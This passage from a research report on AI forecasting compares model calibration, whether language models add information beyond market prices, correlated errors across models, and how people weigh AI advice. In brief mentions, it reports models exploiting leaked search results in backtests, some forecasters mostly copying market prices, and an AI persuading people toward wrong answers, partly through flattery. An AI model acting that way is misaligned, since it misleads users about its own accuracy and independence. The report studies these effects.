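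| Model | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | Calibration gap | Brier score, Kalshi | Calibration gap, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 11 points | 0.238 | 10 points |
| The same with Platt scaling | 0.142 | 8 points | 0.251 | 15 points |
| Future-as-a-Label-32B | 0.137 | 5 points | 0.258 | 16 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 16 points | 0.258 | 12 points |
| The same with Platt scaling | 0.151 | 9 points | 0.258 | 15 points |
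| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 8 points | 0.244 | 9 points |

On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, training roughly halved the calibration gap for both models. It only slightly improved discrimination, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, which rose from 66% to 68% for the larger model and from 63% to 66% for the smaller one. Much of the gain was therefore in calibration, which simple recalibration can also improve. Recalibrating Qwen3-8B gave a better Brier score than OpenForecaster's training did.

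On Kalshi questions, OpenForecaster still beat the model it was trained from, but Future-as-a-Label was less accurate and less well calibrated than the original Qwen3-32B. It may have learned how often the events in questions written from news articles happen, which would not help with Kalshi's questions.

Mantic trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in a similar way. In a backtest on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so it doesn't show which of them improved. The result also needs confirming on live questions, because gpt-oss-120b exploited leaked search results effectively in the AIA tests. Mantic's bot has placed high in live tournaments, but it may not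 have used this model.

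## Whether AI forecasters add anything to the market price

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions with those of the futures market and superforecasters. The AI did about as well as the market, but its written reasoning showed that it had relied on market prices. A forecaster can score well by repeating the market price, so a good score doesn't show that it adds any information to that price.

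### The Federal Reserve test

According to Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, the FT backtested the AI on decisions since November 2024 and took steps to keep out later information. The FT concluded that the AI "at least does not perform worse" than the market. Harford (2026) reports the same result in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, probably from the same test, since he is an FT columnist.

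A week before the September 2025 meeting, the system listed Polymarket and the CME FedWatch Tool, which converts futures prices into probabilities, as its starting points. Explaining its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The FT concluded that the system lacked "the judgment to see where the market errs".

Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut. The market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% before it rose to a similar level. The Fed cut rates. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was zero. A forecast of 100% has a better expected Brier score than one of 92% only if the true chance is above 96%, and one meeting can't establish that.

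The longer record is better evidence. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the FT journalist Joel Suss, who found that superforecasters beat the futures market on Fed decisions in 2023, 2024 and 2025 up to the time of writing. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* adds that they were 30% more accurate on average in 2024–2025. Both pages are promotional, but the comparisons are the FT's. Part of the advantage may arise because traders pay extra to insure against a surprise, so a price that implies a 92% probability may not mean they believed 92%.

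An AI could learn when to discount a market price, so Good Judgment goes too far in arguing that an AI anchored to market trackers can't resist a market that overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures swung towards no further rate rises and superforecasters, correctly, barely changed their forecasts. The FT test gives no sign, however, that the AI it tested had learned when to discount prices. The Fed sets rates eight times a year, so the test covered only about 14 meetings, too few to detect a modest difference between the AI and the market. It also can't show how the AI would have done without seeing prices.

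### Prices in the ForecastBench prompt

ForecastBench shows entrants on its Tournament leaderboard a price for each market question, usually from about ten days before the forecasts are due. In October 2025 GPT-4.5 led the AI systems on these questions, although several newer models had also entered. Bastani and colleagues attributed its lead to how closely it followed the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Half of them were within half a percentage point of the price, and 26 of 122 matched it exactly.

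Bastani and colleagues preferred to measure progress on market questions with their Baseline leaderboard, where models get no prices or tools. Models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on that leaderboard and by 0.015 on the Tournament leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute has since said it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

Good Judgment pointed out that FRI's July announcement of parity didn't mention copying. It added that nobody had explored whether the leading systems were just "aggregating market prices with extra steps".

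### The copier line

In August 2026, Dominus, a pseudonymous author who published the method and linked the code, examined whether AI forecasters add anything to the market price. On market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from each forecaster's, so a forecaster who always submitted the market price would have an adjusted score of zero. Dominus calls the equivalent score on the Brier Index, ForecastBench's 0-to-100 scale, the copier line. On 11 August the line was 70.9 for someone who copied the price in the prompt. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's best system scored 76.6.

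Dominus tested 527 entries and reported that 442 scored significantly worse than the price they were shown. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, two entries appeared to beat the market, Cassi and the superforecaster median. Luck alone should produce about two, because by Dominus' count 90 entries might be about as accurate as the market, and each would have a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat it at the usual threshold.

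Dominus still thinks it is fair to read those two results without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its benchmark before it had any results, but weaker for Cassi, which FRI singled out for its high score on largely the same questions.

The figure of 442 also needs a qualification, because the test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was about ten days newer than the price in the prompt. The newer price was more accurate, scoring 0.0767 on 3,175 settled questions against 0.0843 for the older one. When Dominus compared the 273 entries on the public leaderboard with the older price, 204 of them (75%) did no better than copying it. FRI told Dominus that it uses the newer price because Tournament entrants have tools and could look it up.

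FRI also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Across 30 runs, including the price improved the score by a median of 15.7 index points. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it (Brier scores of about 0.235 and 0.102). Copying the price would have scored better, with a Brier score of 0.085. Alur and colleagues had already noted the same of the best model in the 2024 round. The models in FRI's paired runs had no search tools, so these results are weak evidence about a system like Cassi's.

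Some of the stronger entries closely match market prices. In one entry among the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. Dominus cautions that this doesn't prove copying. Many of the questions are nearly settled, so two independent forecasters will often both give a probability of 1%.

### Accuracy and added information

A forecaster that scores worse than the market price may still have information that the price doesn't reflect. Suppose a market gives 50% to each of 100 events, but half of them really have a 60% chance and the other half a 40% chance. A language model can tell the two groups apart but is badly overconfident, giving 90% to the first group and 10% to the second. The model's expected Brier score is 0.33, much worse than the market's 0.25, since lower is better. But a forecast a quarter of the way from the market price to the model's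 forecast gives the correct probabilities, 60% and 40%, and scores 0.24.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, set out the general rule. If the price is g, the model's forecast is f and the outcome is y, the mixed forecast is g + λ(f − g), where λ is the fraction of the way it moves towards the model. Its Brier score is

price's Brier score + 2λM + λ²A

Here A is the average of (f − g)², which measures how much the model and the market disagree, and M is the average of (f − g)(g − y). M is negative when the model tends to forecast above the price on events the market underrates and below it on events the market overrates. The best λ is −M/A, which improves the score by M²/A. In the example, M is −0.04 and A is 0.16, so the best λ is 0.25 and the gain is 0.01. A model that copies the price has f = g on every question, so it scores as well as the market but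 adds nothing to the price.

Subtracting the market's score from every forecaster's score on a leaderboard can't show whether any of them adds information to the market price, because the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions stays the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) makes this point with the market questions from the July 2024 round. The best AI entry, a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100, while the price itself scored 0.069.

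Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much information forecasters add to the market price. It fitted one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that also uses a forecaster's probability, then compared their log scores. An extra variable always improves the fit a little by chance, especially when there are few questions, so Vaticinus subtracted the expected chance improvement. Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, FRI's own runs of language models added about 0.001 to the average log score, which raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. Newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters added about 0.09, or 9%.

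The finding about the models rests on about 371,000 forecasts, but the human figure is much less secure. It comes from 23 people and 56 questions, and each person answered too few questions for Vaticinus to check the result on questions held out of the fit. Vaticinus also seems to have used the older price from the prompt. It reports a score of 0.087 for the superforecasters' median and 0.131 for the price, where lower is better. Dominus uses the newer price on almost the same questions and reports 0.083 and 0.100. More than half of the superforecasters' lead over the older price may therefore reflect ten days of extra news, which models without search couldn't read.

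Plain models also do badly when they and the market have roughly the same information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) averaged several models' forecasts and compared them with prices on the betting site Manifold from August 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The average forecast had about twice the Brier score of the price. This somewhat favours the market, since the other models' training data ended earlier.

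### Mixing weak models with better forecasts

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether models that forecast worse than the market can still improve its forecasts. They used 4,974 settled yes-or-no questions, each with an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Four open models, the largest being OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave probabilities without search and without seeing the outside forecast. The researchers then combined the forecasts, using separate weights for each source. They set the weights using only questions that had settled before each forecast date, as a real user would have to.

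The best model alone scored 0.0946, 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast, which scored 0.0757 (lower is better). The mixture scored 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement on the outside forecast, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. The absolute gain is 0.0025, about what a forecaster would gain by correcting probabilities that are consistently five percentage points off.

| Source of the outside forecast | Questions | Outside forecast | Mixture | Improvement |
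|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Crowd forecasts from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| INFER, a forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Statistical forecasts of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |

The gain on Polymarket could easily be due to chance. Models helped most where few people had traded or forecast. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the lowest participation, the mixture moved about 20% of the way towards the models, compared with 3% in the quarter with the highest. In a separate test on later questions, the gain was 0.0020 in the low-participation group and 0.0001 in the high-participation group. This is probably because the price in a busy market already reflects the information a model uses, though busy and quiet markets may also cover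 different subjects.

Showing the models the outside forecast improved their average score from 0.102 to 0.098, but the maximum gain from combining their forecasts with the outside one fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. An organization that already has a market price is therefore better off getting the model's forecast without showing it the price, then combining the two. The models' stated confidence predicted when to trust them over the outside forecast no better than chance, while their past record predicted it noticeably better.

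A model's forecast can add to the market price even when the model has seen that price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied "mention markets", where traders bet on whether company executives will use a certain word on an earnings call. Researchers showed a model the market price, asked it to revise the price in light of the evidence, and then cautiously averaged the original and revised figures. The average consistently beat the market price alone.

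The evidence from Tiwari and colleagues has two main weaknesses. The gain was similar, at 0.0023, on a separate set of 1,173 questions from 2026, but the interval included zero. The forecasts were made after the events, so any outcomes a model had learned in training would count as information the market lacked. The team reduced this risk by using only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's cutoff. On the other hand, the results probably understate what the best systems could add, because the models were small and had no search.

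### What search adds

Alur and colleagues tested a stronger system, the AIA Forecaster, on the ForecastBench questions that come from forecasting platforms. They ran it with and without search, and with and without the market price.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model without search, with the price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, without the price | 0.085 |
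| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

When the model was given the market price but could not search, its forecasts were less accurate than the price itself, as were those of FRI's own models. With search, it was more accurate than the price even without being given it. The version with both search and the price scored 0.074, level with the superforecasters on the same questions. There were only 76 questions, and the ForecastBench price was about ten days old. If the system could read news published after that price was recorded, part of its lead over the price came from the delay.

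The team then looked for the best weighted average of the system's forecast and the price. On the ForecastBench questions, the system got 87% of the weight, and the average scored 0.079, slightly worse than the system alone. On the 322 questions from busier markets, the price got two-thirds of the weight, and the average scored 0.106, against 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the system alone.

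The interval for the system's weight on the busier markets ran from 12% to 47%, which is evidence that its forecasts contained information the price didn't reflect. But this was a backtest, and leaked answers could produce the same result. On 64 live markets, where leaks weren't possible, the system scored slightly better than the price, but that is too few questions to show whether it adds information.

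### Questions that have no market

Good Judgment's complaint about copying the market price also applies to people. Dominus found that the superforecasters saw the price on all 90 of their market questions, and that some used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Good forecasters routinely start from a price and adjust it, so Cassi's check against the market isn't a flaw in itself. FRI's comparison of Cassi with the superforecasters is fair in this respect, since both could see the price.

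An AI forecaster that copies the market price misleads a user who treats it as a second opinion. If the market price implies a 70% chance and the AI forecasts 70% because it read that price, their agreement is no reason to be more confident.

The best reply to the critics is that most questions have no market. Alexander argues that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A company that wants to know whether a supplier will go bankrupt has no market price to consult. An AI that could answer that question with the accuracy of a busy market would be valuable even if it never beat one.

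Using AI forecasters where no market price exists works only if they can match the market without seeing its prices. Alur and colleagues warn that access to prices can hide differences in ability, which matters particularly when extrapolating to such areas. The relevant tests therefore hide the price, and their results are mixed. Plain models without search did worse than the price, and FRI's own runs of them did little better than always forecasting 50%. The AIA Forecaster, with the main prediction-market sites blocked, did at least as well as the price on ForecastBench and in its live test, but worse on the 322 questions from busier markets.

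Even these tests may overstate how well an AI would do on the supplier question. News reports quote betting odds and analysts' expectations, so an AI can still find some of the consensus when the market sites are blocked. Events that attract traders also get news coverage, while a search about an obscure supplier may find very little. Alexander, who is optimistic about AI forecasting, says researchers still need to learn how far its accuracy falls on less traditional questions.

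## Shared errors among language models

A company could ask several AI systems the same question and treat their agreement as confirmation. Suppose three systems each give a supplier an 80% chance of going bankrupt, or odds of 4 to 1, and the chance before seeing any evidence was 50%. If each system had found independent evidence, the combined odds would be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If all three had relied on the same article, the right answer would still be 80%. How much a second or third system adds depends on error correlation, the degree to which forecasters are wrong on the same questions in the same direction.

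### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, so that each one's errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The error variance of their average forecast, as a share of one forecaster's, is

r + (1 − r)/n

If each forecaster's error has a variance of 1, averaging ten forecasters with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.10. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasters reduces it only to 0.64, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 0.60. Adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 0.60, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

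If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of r with one another, the group is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters, which can't exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are worth about 1.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this formula to nine language models grading answers and found that they were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent graders. On all three of its datasets, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

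The formula also leaves out bias. If every forecaster leans five points towards Yes, so does their average.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models by how often two of them choose the same wrong answer to a question both get wrong. It leaves out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. The data are 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford.

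| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict in every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm. Models therefore don't fail independently, but this comparison doesn't show that they fail more alike than people do. Exam writers include tempting wrong options, and people who get a question wrong would also tend to pick those.

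More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. In a regression, the estimated rate was about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points on Helm but seven on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added eight.

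Models from different companies can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, where the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote must have done worse partly because it counted weak and strong models equally.

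### How far forecasts from different companies agree

Exam questions have settled answers, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models received each question and its background but could not search. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

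That correlation overstates how many mistakes the models share. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% was too low, so errors on a yes-or-no question all point the same way. Suppose ten forecasters know that an event has a 50% chance, but each one's forecast is off by about ten points, independently of the others. Each forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.26, of which 0.25 is unavoidable. Measured against the outcome, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, yet averaging the ten forecasts removes nine-tenths of the avoidable error.

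Spiro compares the 0.77 with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but the human figure comes from earlier research, not from these questions. The Brier scores, which averaged 0.175 for the models and 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd, allow a rough correction for unavoidable error. If all of the crowd's error was unavoidable and the models knew nothing that the crowd didn't, the correlation in the rest of the models' errors was still between 0.5 and 0.6, so the models did share many mistakes that better forecasters avoided.

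Squared errors have no direction, so measuring their correlation removes some of this distortion. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) measured this correlation for four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, again without search. The average correlation was 0.42 on questions that settled by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those that settled after June 2025. Most of the rise was among the Claude models. The correlation may have been lower on older questions because some models had learned the outcomes and others had not. If so, backtests with leaked answers make models look more independent than they will be on live questions.

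Two live tests in 2026 found close agreement between newer models. In one of them, *LLM-SoccerArena*, seven models' forecasts for World Cup matches had an average correlation of 0.943. This measures agreement between the models' forecasts, not their errors, and much of it is probably sound, since the models should agree on which team is stronger. Such close agreement still leaves little to gain from pooling the forecasts.

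In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three said Buy at least 95% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from independent voters of the same accuracy.

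The study covered only 24 stocks, most of them in technology, and did not count a Hold as a call. DeepSeek issued 205 Sells, and at least 170 of them must have come when Claude or Gemini made no call on that stock. The 0.96 therefore overstates how much the models agreed.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Spiro suggests that the models agreed because of overlapping training text, similar use of human feedback in training, and similar designs, but could not separate their effects. The models in Spiro's test saw no search results or market prices, so those can't explain the agreement.

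Language models may learn some of their shared errors from common human misjudgements in their training text. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of Yes on much the same subjects as the models did. For example, both were about 25 points too high on technology questions. Across five subjects, the correlation between the crowd's bias and the models' bias was 0.87. However, five subjects are too few to rely on, and the correlation was −0.28 on questions from after ChatGPT's release.

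Systems that search can also share errors by reading the same pages. Of the bots that Metaculus itself ran in spring 2026, the 12 highest-scoring all used the same news service, AskNews, so all 12 missed any announcement that the service missed.

The simplest cause of shared errors is copying, since any two systems that follow market prices as closely as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench will both make the market's errors. But models don't always follow the market. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of ten models' errors and the size of the market's. Having different errors from the market is useful only if the forecaster is accurate enough. When Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points, it was usually right if the market was near 50%, but only 20% of the time on questions the market priced as nearly settled.

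### Many users, one error

When many decision-makers rely on the same model, economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. In a 2021 paper, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can all make worse hires by adopting the same screening algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. When the algorithm misjudges an applicant, no other employer assesses that person independently.

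Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with language models and real résumés. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% received none. Good screening would also cause some of these rejections, since every employer should reject an applicant who is wrong for the job. Kim and colleagues also cite work arguing that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

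An insurer, a bank and a ministry that use forecasts from three companies' models may believe they have three independent opinions. If the models share an error, all three institutions can act on it at once. Banks that used the same risk models had a similar problem when holdings that seemed diversified lost value together.

### People share errors too

Other kinds of forecasting models can also have errors with a correlation of 0.6. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that research teams built from the same case counts and submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the Covid-19 pandemic. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.60, and often more than 0.95 within groups of similar models. By the formula, 28 such models would be worth only 1.6 independent ones.

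Human forecasters read the same news and can hold the same biases, as the Metaculus crowd apparently did on technology. None of these studies measured how strongly errors correlate among individual people and among language models on the same forecasting questions, so it is unknown how much more alike the models' errors are.

Even highly correlated forecasts are worth combining. Averaging ten runs of o3 improved the Brier score of Alur and colleagues' system by only 3.6%, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.96 between runs, including the unavoidable part. The gain is small but requires only more computing time. Adding bots indiscriminately can make the combined forecast worse, as the poor result of the 274-bot team in Metaculus' summer tournament showed.

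### Weaker models with different errors

A less accurate forecaster can improve a combination if its errors are different enough. For example, if a strong model has a Brier score of 0.15, averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model lowers the score to 0.146 when their errors have a correlation of 0.95. Averaging with a weaker model that scores 0.18 lowers it further, to 0.144, when the correlation is 0.75. In general, giving the weaker model some weight helps if the correlation is below the square root of the ratio of the stronger model's Brier score to the weaker model's, which is 0.91 here.

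*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a study for Mantic, compared ways of combining forecasts from five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus' spring 2025 bot tournament. It scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts per question with no more than three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from Mantic's own trained version of gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

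Grok ranked only third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest model to replace. The best combination of models without it scored 1.7 points lower than the best combination overall, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and they chose the best of 101 combinations on the same questions they used to score them, so part of Grok's advantage is probably luck.

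Nostreambot also includes Grok because it makes different errors, but mixing models has shown no clear benefit across the field. Among spring bot makers who answered a survey, combining different models had a correlation of −0.10 with a bot's score, which is well within the range expected by chance.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* used a statistical method to weight forecasts from 15 models. On 94 questions that settled after every model's training cutoff, the weighted combination scored 0.241 and the plain average 0.313 (lower is better). Models whose errors differed from the rest tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48), but the weights had almost no relation to accuracy. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement could have come from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50% rather than from differences between the models. With only 15 models, the correlation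 of 0.48 could also be chance.

### Restoring some independence

Developers can also let models read each other's reasoning before they settle on a number. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this with groups of three models on 202 Metaculus questions, using log loss, a version of the log score on which lower is better. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same information, reading each other's forecasts improved the log loss of the group's median forecast from 0.501 to 0.481. With three copies of one model, it worsened from 0.525 to 0.545, though this could be chance. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) also found no gain from discussion among copies of the same model.

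The improvement for mixed groups had a p-value of 0.017, but this was one of four tests, so the experiment needs repeating. The mixed groups were already ahead before discussion, as the variance formula predicts if models from different companies share fewer errors than copies of one model do.

Copies of one model can make different forecasts if they read different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini up to 20 documents on each of 250 Polymarket questions. In one version, every copy read all the documents and saw the others' forecasts. After one round of discussion, their disagreement had fallen by about three-quarters, and their errors were almost perfectly correlated. In the other, all three read the most relevant half of the documents, and each read a separate share of the rest. They exchanged arguments and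 the documents behind them, but not probabilities.

The first version, in which the copies shared everything, scored 0.182, and the second scored 0.165. Forecasting 23.2%, the share of events that happened, for every question would have scored 0.178, better than the first version but worse than the second.

Hiding the probabilities was enough to produce this gain, since three copies that all read every document but exchanged only arguments also scored 0.165. On 231 questions from another benchmark, splitting the documents did help, with a score of 0.221 against 0.243 for copies that read everything and exchanged only arguments. Splitting the documents is therefore promising but not reliably better than only hiding the probabilities, which is simpler and worked on one of the two sets.

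Changing only a model's instructions has helped less. Some bot makers have one model answer as several characters, such as an optimist and a sceptic, and average the forecasts. One prize winner in autumn 2025 called this a mistake, and two small experiments found little or no improvement.

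## People forecasting with an AI assistant

A person who consults an AI forecaster has to reconcile its forecast with their own. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a supplier going bankrupt at 50% and an AI system says 80%. The manager can adopt the 80%, keep the 50% or choose something in between. The best choice depends on how accurate each forecaster is and how correlated their errors are, and people usually know neither.

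### An early experiment with GPT-4 Turbo

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant makes ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023 they recruited 1,152 people online and asked them to forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a US share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the rouble's exchange rate. They kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used their assistant at least once.

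The researchers gave each person one of three assistants at random:

- GPT-4 Turbo, with a prompt telling it to forecast as superforecasters do, for example by starting from base rates.
- GPT-4 Turbo, with a prompt telling it to be overconfident and to neglect base rates.
- DaVinci-003, an older and weaker OpenAI model, with an instruction not to forecast at all. This was the control group.

When the researchers asked both versions of GPT-4 Turbo for forecasts directly, the badly prompted version was less accurate on all six questions. It overestimated migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the well-prompted version.

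The table gives people's average error, scaled to make the questions comparable (lower is better). It also gives the error of each group's median forecast, with and without a question about the bitcoin network's computing power.

| Assistant | Individuals, all questions | Individuals, without bitcoin | Group median, all questions | Group median, without bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci-003, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
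| GPT-4 Turbo, good prompt | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, bad prompt | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the good assistant cut people's errors by 24% and the bad one by 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The bitcoin question distorted the comparison, perhaps because many people confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The bad assistant led people to give much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The team had not planned to drop the question, but its reason for doing so is plausible.

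Surprisingly, even the bad assistant helped. People can't simply have copied it, because on the share index its forecast was worse than the other assistant's, yet its users had smaller errors. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. The experiment can't settle this because the control group also had an AI, although one that refused to forecast. It therefore doesn't show how much better people did than they would have done alone.

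### Better individuals, worse crowds

If an assistant pulls everyone towards the same number, fewer of their errors cancel out. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this only indirectly, by measuring the accuracy of each group's median forecast. With all six questions included, they found no harm. But without the bitcoin question, the bad assistant's users were individually more accurate than the control group, while their median forecast had almost twice the control group's error. Shared errors would produce this pattern. The control group's guesses were poor but scattered on both sides of the truth, while the bad assistant's users may have erred in the same direction.

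Five questions are too few to establish the pattern, but *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites another experiment in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate. The good assistant did not make the median less accurate, so the risk depends on how biased the AI is.

Spiro looked for the same effect on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By February 2023 the crowd's forecasts had moved towards those that language models later gave, but mostly because both were moving towards the eventual outcome. After allowing for that, the crowd had closed about 2% of its gap with the models (95% interval −3% to 7%). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. It is also weak evidence about forecasters' habits today, because ChatGPT had been available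 for only about two months and was much weaker than the models Spiro used for comparison.

### When people follow a wrong answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-choice questions that mixed trivia, misleading puzzles and forecasts. On each question, a chat partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them.

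When the partner argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Some would have chosen it unaided, so the ten-point difference between Claude and the human is more informative than either figure alone. When the partner argued for the right answer, people chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. The results combine all three kinds of question, so they don't show whether people's forecasts are easier or harder to sway than their other answers.

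Claude's messages expressed more conviction than the humans'. Liu and colleagues think this may explain Claude's advantage, but they did not test it by varying conviction. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, while the humans' did not.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out that it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with questions on science, logic and probability. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, an AI adviser argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. The experiments then measured how often it persuaded participants in the fifth.

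| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| People got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted an adviser that was always right no more than one that was always wrong. They trusted the AI at first and stopped only when they saw it fail. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, people followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65%.

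Both the AI's answer and how persuasively it argues seem to matter. A conversation with the AI persuaded people much more often than a single line giving its answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely linked with successful persuasion. Arguing for the truth made the AI more persuasive only when people were already confident in their own answer.

These were not forecasting questions, but forecasters are usually more like the people who got no feedback than those who learned the right answer each time. Outcomes may not be known for months, and one miss doesn't show that an adviser is bad, since even a well-calibrated adviser should be wrong one time in ten when it gives a 90% probability.

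*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how far people move towards advice when they forecast. People gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system and 0.55 to both a personal AI assistant and a human expert. A manager who starts at 50% and is advised 80% would move to 69.5% with a weight of 0.65 and to 66.5% with a weight of 0.55. The 95% intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 0.79 for the company's system and 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal assistant), so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer one to the other. Final forecasts were more accurate on average than initial ones.

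### Do skilled forecasters gain or lose?

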